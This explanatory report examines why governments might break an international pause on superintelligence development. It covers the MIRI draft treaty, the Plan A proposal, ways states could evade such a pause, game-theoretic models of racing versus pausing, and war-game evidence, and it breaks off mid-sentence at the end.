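# Incentives to break an AI pause when superintelligence is believed to be near

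## What an AI pause is and what counts as breaking one

An AI pause is a binding stop on building AI systems more capable than an agreed level, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Most people who want one think that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could arrive within years, and that nobody yet knows how to control it. A government that expects superintelligence soon has more reason to sign a pause but also more reason to break it, because it will expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain enormous power and will fear a rival getting there first.

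Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, described both effects in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time favours them and so see little need for a deal. They might want one once they conclude that superintelligence is a few years off and that the United States will have it first. But he conceded that a president or company head with a real chance of controlling the first superintelligence might be tempted to race for it. He expects almost everyone else to gain from a deal, but a pause needs the consent of those few leaders.

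### Superintelligence, compute and the speed of progress

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition is hard to use in a treaty because inspectors can't test for superintelligence before someone has built it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever their actual purpose. Inspectors can therefore judge whether a party has broken the pause from quantities they can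 measure, without having to prove intent.

The main quantity is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. They often count chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ such operations a second. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists compute among the most promising points for checking on developers, because frontier AI depends on it and governments can control where the hardware goes or have its design changed.

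A fixed limit on training compute loosens over time because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in training methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that held for five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took about 240 times as many at the start. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

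An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that happens when AI systems do AI research and each better system speeds up the development of the next. Scher and colleagues think this loop could lead to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028.

### How a pause differs from a slowdown, a ban and a voluntary stop

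In a slowdown, developers keep making more capable systems, but more slowly. In a permanent ban, they stop for good. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, for instance, prohibits a type of weapon and names no condition under which states may take it up again. A pause either has an end date or describes what would end it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, but this was a proposal for a pause, because the prohibition would last only until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The difference affects incentives because a party to a permanent ban gives up the technology altogether, while a party to a pause has to think about who will be ahead when it ends.

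A single company can also pause voluntarily, but this binds nobody else, and the company can resume whenever it likes. Its rivals may also catch up soon. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. One company's lead over its domestic rivals is presumably shorter than one country's lead over another.

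### Ways to break a pause, and who might do it

A party can leave a pause openly. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states forgo nuclear weapons, then left it and acquired them. The MIRI draft lets a state leave legally after twelve months' notice, but according to MIRI's *Summary*, the other parties may use those months to make sure that it does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and the departing state must cooperate. A government that wants to race is unlikely to help dismantle its own data centres first, and would more plausibly skip the notice period and start racing.

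A secret project is attractive for a different reason, which is that the violator keeps benefiting from everyone else's restraint while it works. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a scenario in which China signs a deal, hides 1.5% of its chips from the inspectors and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can.

A party can also get around the limits while claiming to respect them. The MIRI draft obliges parties to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A developer could spread one large training run over many clusters just below that size, so the draft counts chips as a single cluster if they work together over a network. Scher and colleagues also worry that if the treaty covered only machine learning, the approach behind current systems, researchers could race ahead with some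 other kind of AI. Such breaches put the other parties in an awkward position, since each step may look too small to justify ending the agreement.

A state like North Korea could break a pause treaty, but so could a company that reports a small training run and carries out a large one. The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for the companies on its territory and requires a state that discovers a forbidden run to halt and report it. States need domestic law to enforce this, just as the United States needed an act of Congress in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

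A researcher without a data centre could weaken every limit based on operation counts by publishing a training method that needs far fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to interview many of them, and their draft forbids publishing or teaching prohibited methods. It is uncertain whether American courts would accept this ban. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the secrecy rules for nuclear research violate freedom of speech.

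These actors can be hard to tell apart from outside. In Kokotajlo's example of smuggled chips, the Chinese government may not know where the chips are, but American officials would still be inclined to suspect a secret state project.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries, and each would hold a veto over its decisions. The draft's central provisions limit training.

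| Operations used in training | Rule | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free, with no report | About a week on 16 H100 chips |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only | The upper end would take the same 16 chips about two years |
| Over 10²³, on a model older than the treaty | Banned | By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ |
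| Over 10²⁴ | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ |

The ban thus starts below what developers were already doing in 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit the number of operations instead and set that limit low. Older models have a separate rule because many are already public, and governments cannot recall those but can try to stop people from improving them much. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each party would move its larger clusters into declared facilities open to inspection. The chips there could keep serving existing AI models to customers.

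Limits on training would not be enough because algorithms keep improving, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A joint technical body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if research continued, the cluster size that inspectors must monitor would shrink by a factor of three a year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

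The pause would last as long as the danger does, "potentially decades". Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. In their view, five years might lower the risk considerably but might also not be enough.

One premise of the draft may be out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about what finished models were doing. They also warned that models able to automate AI research would need controls on use, which are more intrusive. A government adopting the text at the end of 2026 would have to determine whether models can already do this.

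### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. On 9 July 2026, it published Plan A, its proposal for avoiding both outcomes (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). In the announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A's scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group gives a 5–20% chance that something like this will happen.

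The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace what the group estimates is all but a percent or two of the existing ones. They then move the chips into licensed data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. Training resumes there under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. Companies publish the logs of their training data centres, including their models' designs and training methods. Data centres that serve customers stay private, and so do the finished models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy.

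Compute keeps growing while the deal is in force, quickly enough that the parties use tradable compute permits to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. If the deal collapsed, the race would therefore restart with far more hardware than before, so the group proposes that the parties should then destroy whatever they built after signing.

Under the plan, AI development halts completely in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human experts in every profession. Large numbers of these systems then spend the following years on alignment research. If that work succeeds, superintelligence follows around 2040. Otherwise, the halt can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo says the plan as a whole is a pause in one sense but not in another. In the terms used above, it is a slowdown that turns into a pause. A party can break the plan even during the slowdown, by exceeding the capability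 ceiling or training in secret.

So an act that breaches one design can be routine under the other. A run of 10²⁵ operations breaks the MIRI agreement wherever it takes place. Under Plan A, the same run would be acceptable if it took place in an audited data centre, its logs were published and its result stayed below the ceiling.

This stems from a disagreement about how long governments keep their promises. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last decades because alignment may take that long, and they accept that the agreement could fail sooner. Alexander writes that the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. He points to New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years. If he is right, an agreement has perhaps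 a decade or two to achieve its purpose. Two cases are weak evidence for that estimate, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a counterexample.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

No international pause is in force. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he believes AI development may be approaching a point where it needs little or no human involvement, and he wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its four guardrails are human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. None of them caps AI capability, but a strict reading of the human control guardrail could still come close to a pause, because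 nobody can currently guarantee control over a superintelligence.

In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed on what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also said the two leaders had settled on the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese state agency's report, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses only "artificial intelligence" and describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

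The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the US-China AI dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

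MIRI has sketched a route from talks like these to a treaty. The two countries would first track chips at home and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits that each could verify only after that. The incident channel agreed in September resembles the secure channels in MIRI's plan. Xinhua's account of the agreement contains nothing about tracking chips or giving notice of training runs.

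## What being first to superintelligence is thought to be worth

Suppose the United States and China had signed a pause, and one of them was now thinking of breaking it to build superintelligence first. The gamble makes sense only if its leaders believe five things:

1. Superintelligence is near.
2. They can reach it with the chips, people and methods they have.
3. It would put them far enough ahead to dominate every rival.
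4. They would be able to control it.
5. Their rivals could not catch up afterwards.

Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that lets its holder dominate all rivals permanently. A leader who gave each of the five beliefs an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would expect the gamble to succeed about one time in three. But the beliefs are linked. Very fast progress, for instance, makes a decisive lead more likely but the AI harder to control.

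A government might break the pause because it wants that dominance for itself, or because it fears that a rival will build superintelligence first, even if it has no wish to dominate. A government acting out of fear needs to hold fewer of the five beliefs, since a rival's superintelligence could be a disaster for everyone else whether or not the rival controlled it. But it must also think that the rival is cheating or soon will be, and inspections can reassure it about that. Inspections work less well on a government that hopes to gain. They may catch it cheating, but the surer it is that its rivals have stopped, the longer the lead it can expect from starting again.

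### Whether a defector could get there

A government that has signed a pause probably already holds the first belief, but it may not be able to build a superintelligence while breaking the pause. If it withdraws openly, it keeps all its data centres but alerts its rivals. A breach that they notice restarts the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that at most one party can win, and that it might not be the United States.

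A secret project can use only what it can hide. With 1.5% of China's chips, as in the Plan A scenario, it would need training methods about 67 times as efficient to match what all of China's chips could do when the pause began. If efficiency tripled every year, the rate MIRI's researchers cite, this would take just under four years. A small hidden team might be slower, because the tripling comes from a worldwide research effort that the pause is meant to stop, but it might be faster if AI systems could do most of its research.

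### Whether the lead would be decisive and would last

The usual argument for a decisive advantage is that a developer could run many copies of an AI that does any cognitive work. The copies would speed up science and industry, giving the developer economic and then military superiority. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions how large a lead this would take. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, but its argument applies to any AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage.

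AI progress can be pictured as a series of capability levels. People who favour racing tend to assume that one of these levels is decisive, so whoever reaches it dominates even a rival one level below. But the advantage may instead depend on how far ahead the leader is. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm rivals at level 15 but be no use against rivals at level 29.

Getting that far ahead may be hard. Catching up tends to be cheaper than pushing the frontier forward, partly because a rival can train its own model on the leader's outputs. A rival could also steal the leader's model. Most experts put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where level five means holding off the most determined operations of the best-equipped states. A country that expected to be dominated might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report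 from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the US government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and Chinese planners have presumably considered doing the same if the US does.

If an intelligence explosion compressed years of progress into months, a head start of a few months might be worth fifteen levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make it less likely that anyone stayed in control, and that a country that lost control of its AI would have no advantage. They admit that none of their arguments is conclusive.

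The doubts about the size of the lead assume an open race, and they are weaker for a pause. In an open race, the leader's rivals keep advancing. During a pause they stay at level 15 while the defector moves on, so the same rate of progress produces a much larger lead. They also can't steal from or bomb a project they don't know about. A defector with enough chips therefore has its best chance of a decisive lead while its project is secret. Once the others find out, the objections mostly apply again.

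Even a large lead might not last. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three. A defender of racing could reply that the United States never used its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, whereas the owner of a superintelligence might immediately use it to stop everyone else from building one. The owner would need both the will and the means to act quickly. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would first have to apply it to specific tasks, at a reasonable cost, to gain wealth or military power. This argument is stronger for human-level AI than for superintelligence, which could presumably work out the applications itself.

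### Why racing could defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it military dominance, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argue that on these assumptions a racing state would risk war with another great power, losing control of the superintelligence, and the end of its own political system.

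A superintelligence would have to neutralise a nuclear power's weapons to dominate that country. A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would see a project to build one as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The rival might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a limited nuclear strike, hoping that the war would stay limited.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this and find none convincing. The rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, so there would be no reason to race against them. The project might stay secret, but Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely given the energy, hardware and staff it would need. Or the rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. If rivals can steal the research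 by spying, the leader loses its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

The best reply is that bombing a nuclear power's data centres could be suicidal too. A rival would not know exactly how close the project was to success, so it might hesitate until too late. The danger of attack also does not necessarily make a race less intense. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a game, in which "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes each give both sides more reason to compete.

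If the racers' assumptions are right, losing control of the AI is also more dangerous. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of the superpowers could defeat the country that built it. A decisive lead probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to test whether methods for controlling weaker systems still worked.

Those who favour racing argue that slowing AI down also slows safety work, because safety researchers need powerful AI to study and may need it to do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier systems help but think racing wastes them. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next replaces it. Much safety research also aims to find out when a system is too dangerous to develop further, which is of little use to a government that has decided not to stop.

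A defector might argue that it would build superintelligence more carefully than its rival. This is a good reason to go first only if someone is bound to build it soon, and a working pause makes that less likely.

The third danger is that whoever controlled the superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely, and that liberal democracy would probably not survive even if the United States won the race. But they treat the state as a single actor, and the person who decides whether to race may not share its interests. A president who expected to control the superintelligence might find that power over other citizens attractive.

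They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own system. Going ahead therefore carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, while holding back carries a 20% risk, so a government that cares only about its own survival goes ahead.

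The example leaves out war. Holding back would be safer if going ahead also carried more than about an 11% chance of ruinous war, or if a pause with good inspections cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. The case for breaking a pause is therefore strongest for a government that thinks its own project is safe and inspections are unreliable.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that starting to race makes a country's opponents more likely to follow.

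### Years of life

People could benefit from superintelligence without dominating anyone. If it could cure disease and reverse ageing, many people would die because of a long pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models this trade-off, considering only the interests of people alive today.

He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If it also had a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy would be (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than the 40 years expected without it as long as *x* is below 97%.

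Waiting is worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The launch date that maximises life expectancy is then

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

or today, if the result is negative.

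Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The fraction in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or about 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by *r* gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 18.6%. Waiting another year would cut the risk by just under two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, most of whom would have survived a launch. At this rate of safety progress, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%, whatever it was at the start, so with a starting risk of 20% the best wait is only eight months.

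In this example, life expectancy is 700 years with an immediate launch, about 910 with a launch after 9.4 years, and about 670 with a launch after 30 years. A 30-year pause, which MIRI's draft treaty would allow, would therefore be worse for the average person than an immediate launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

Older people have more reason to hurry. In the same example, someone with 15 years left would do best to wait two and a half years. Most of the people who could order a breach are much older than the average person in Bostrom's model. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, though it is unknown whether either man thinks in these terms.

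The best wait depends heavily on the assumptions. If people value future years 3% less for each year of delay, it rises to 11.3 years in the 50% example. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years. Counting only the life-years of living people matters more. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the paper's stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view.

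A government that would break a pause to lengthen lives, rather than to gain dominance, has little reason to care who builds the superintelligence, provided that its benefits spread. It could try to negotiate a shorter pause before cheating. Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers could test the real system.

He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and lists fourteen ways this might happen, several of which involve evasion. Parties to an international agreement might move their work into covert programmes, or accuse each other of doing so until a conflict breaks out. Development might shift to less cooperative countries, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. Chips and methods might also pile up unused and cause an explosive advance once the pause ends. He sees more promise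 in a short halt late in AI development, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

### What Washington and Beijing believe

American officials often write about a race with China but seldom say exactly what the winner would get. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. A government that writes this could be expecting a decisive strategic advantage, or it could equally be thinking of exports, jobs and better weapons. At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that most American politicians wanted a general technological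 lead over China, and that the idea of a race to superintelligence had not yet influenced policy much.

Some American lawmakers take the dangers seriously but don't expect a single moment at which one side wins. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting between Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions. The participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could threaten national security and global stability, and that these risks would grow as systems improved rather than depend on one technical milestone.

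Analysts disagree more about China. Jamestown Foundation (2025) researchers argue that the state has written AGI into its modernisation plans, citing targets in the "AI+" action plan of August 2025. They think Beijing wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide use of AI throughout the economy, and expects each to help the other. SCSP (2025), an American group that studies technological competition, counted two Chinese national programmes openly aimed at AGI and no American programme described that way.

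CNAS, writing a year and a half later, found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was still less central to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in China's public rhetoric or investment for the claim that it was racing to AGI in 2025. According to an essay in American Affairs, perhaps the most influential Chinese view is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. A government that holds this view has little reason to break a pause to be first, because countries gained from electricity by using it widely.

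Public documents are a poor guide to what leaders think in private, and a government that believed in a decisive advantage would have good reason not to say so. But there is much stronger evidence that both governments want to lead in AI generally than that either holds all five beliefs that would justify breaking a pause.

### War games

Experts and officials have acted out the race in war games, which give some idea of how such beliefs affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. The players advised the US president through a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learned that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

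Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. All the players had received the same intelligence, so they disagreed largely because they had different views of what AGI would do.

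According to Rich Girven, RAND has run 52 such exercises using nine scenarios, with players including policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each exercise lasts two hours, which is long enough to show what people recommend when they first hear the news. A real government, however, would argue for weeks while allies, generals and companies pressed their own views.

In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, teams play governments and AI companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers have found that companies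 in the game usually end up racing each other, and that governments which think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman cite the developers' study as evidence for their argument about war.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the moderator decides how likely an invasion becomes, so the results partly reflect what the designers already believed, and because players risk nothing by starting a war. Serving officials have also played such games. In 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, organised a Situation Room simulation of an AI arms race with China, according to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, but its results are classified. Two Moonshots and the Paris session both put their players in a race with no pause in force, so the players' choices are better evidence of why governments might refuse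 to sign a pause than of whether they would break one after years of inspections.

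## How fear of losing control changes the choice

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control deal on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because each side would want to race ahead and fear that the other was about to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects his argument. Who is right depends on how bad each side thinks a loss of control would be, and on how much more likely it becomes when a second country joins the race.

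### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray, even though both would have done better if neither had.

In a trust game, also known as a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects help prefers the stag, but one who expects the other to chase a rabbit chases one too, because waiting alone for a stag brings nothing. An outcome is stable if neither hunter can do better by changing course alone. Hunting the stag together and chasing rabbits separately are both stable, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma only mutual betrayal is.

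In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by cheating even if it knows its rival is complying, so only the threat of a later loss can stop it. In a trust game, a government that knows its rival is complying would rather comply too, so inspectors mainly have to reassure it that the rival is doing so. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust game.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers. Two countries have signed a pause, and each gets 0 as long as both keep it. A country that builds superintelligence safely gets 1 and its rival gets −1. If there is a catastrophe, each gets −*C*, so *C* = 5 means a government thinks catastrophe is five times as bad as losing the race. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if one country races and 25% if both do. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

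A country can then expect these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0 | −0.85 − 0.15*C* |
| **It races** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | −0.25*C* |

When both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out and only the danger is left.

Breaking a rival's pause pays if 0.85 is more than 0.15*C*, which means that *C* is below about 5.7. Answering a racing rival by racing pays if *C* is below 8.5. The kind of game therefore depends on *C*:

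| Cost of catastrophe | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to a race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5.7 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5.7 to 8.5 | Pause | Race | Trust game |
| Above 8.5 | Pause | Pause | Pausing is always best |

So it takes less fear of catastrophe to deter a country from breaking the pause than to deter it from responding to a violation. Leaving aside the harm from a catastrophe, racing improves a country's prospects by 0.85 in both cases. But the country that breaks the pause creates the whole 15% risk, while the country that responds by racing adds ten percentage points to a risk it already faces. A government with *C* = 7 would therefore not break the pause first, but would race if another country broke it.

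The government would also race if it only suspected that its rival was racing. At *C* = 6, racing becomes the better choice once the government thinks there is a 17% chance that its rival is cheating. The threshold rises to 57% at *C* = 7 and 88% at *C* = 8. A government just inside the trust range therefore needs very good inspections to stay in the pause.

The essay on LessWrong uses a similar model and finds that the temptation to break a pause that a rival is keeping does not depend on how bad losing would be. The same is true here, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. If the harm from losing were 3 instead of 1, breaking the pause alone would still be worthwhile only when *C* is below 5.7, but answering a rival's race would be worthwhile up to 18. Fear of a rival's victory therefore doesn't give a government a reason to cheat first, but it makes false alarms much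 more dangerous. The government with *C* = 7 would race if it saw a 15% chance that its rival was cheating, instead of 57%.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, that figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The author considers nine conservative. A commenter objected that winning could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would make the prize much larger and the ratio smaller.

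### What a second racer adds

The threshold for answering a race depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If the risk stayed at 15% when both countries raced, answering would be the better choice however bad catastrophe was. If the risk doubled to 30%, the threshold for answering would equal the threshold for breaking the pause, 5.7, and there would be no trust range. If competition made both sides so careless that the risk rose to 40%, answering would be the better choice only below 3.4. Between 3.4 and 5.7, each country would then want to break the pause but would back down if the other broke it first, so each would have a reason to move quickly.

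Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that the second racer adds nothing. In their model, the first country to reach AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either has rushed. A cautious country facing a rushing rival has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first. Rushing while the rival is cautious pays if

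(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the improvement in the country's chance of being first, multiplied by what being first is worth. If this product exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise it is a trust game. Once the rival has rushed, both countries incur *c* whether or not the other country rushes too, so rushing is always the better reply. Abraham and her co-authors' model therefore has no range in which pausing is best whatever the rival does. They mention that future work could add a higher risk when both countries race.

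*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) draws a bleaker conclusion from the same assumption. Tan compares a country that deploys AGI first (the leader) with one that lets its rival do so (the follower). Let *V* be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, *I* the cost of building it, *D* the damage from a catastrophe, and *S* the follower's share of the value. The leader can expect (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. Tan calls the cases in which a country deploys first, despite expecting to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed, the "suicide region". This region grows as *D* increases. He predicts that even a serious AI accident would not slow the race.

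This is the strongest argument against relying on fear, but it applies to a race that has already started. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy. Under a working pause, a government compares racing with a world in which nobody builds AGI, so the whole risk counts against racing. Tan accepts something close to this, since he expects a country to weigh the danger again if reliable monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. He also expects that restraint to end when monitoring shows that a rival is nearly ready, because the country behind may then rush out an unsafe system. His remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize.

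The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same regardless of who deploys and when. In Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research. A country that joins a race probably makes its rival hurry, which adds to the danger, as in the worked example. Similarly, in RAND's model of the US-China race, adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond more to a rival than to the danger itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe moves paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or drew, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending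 on the group.

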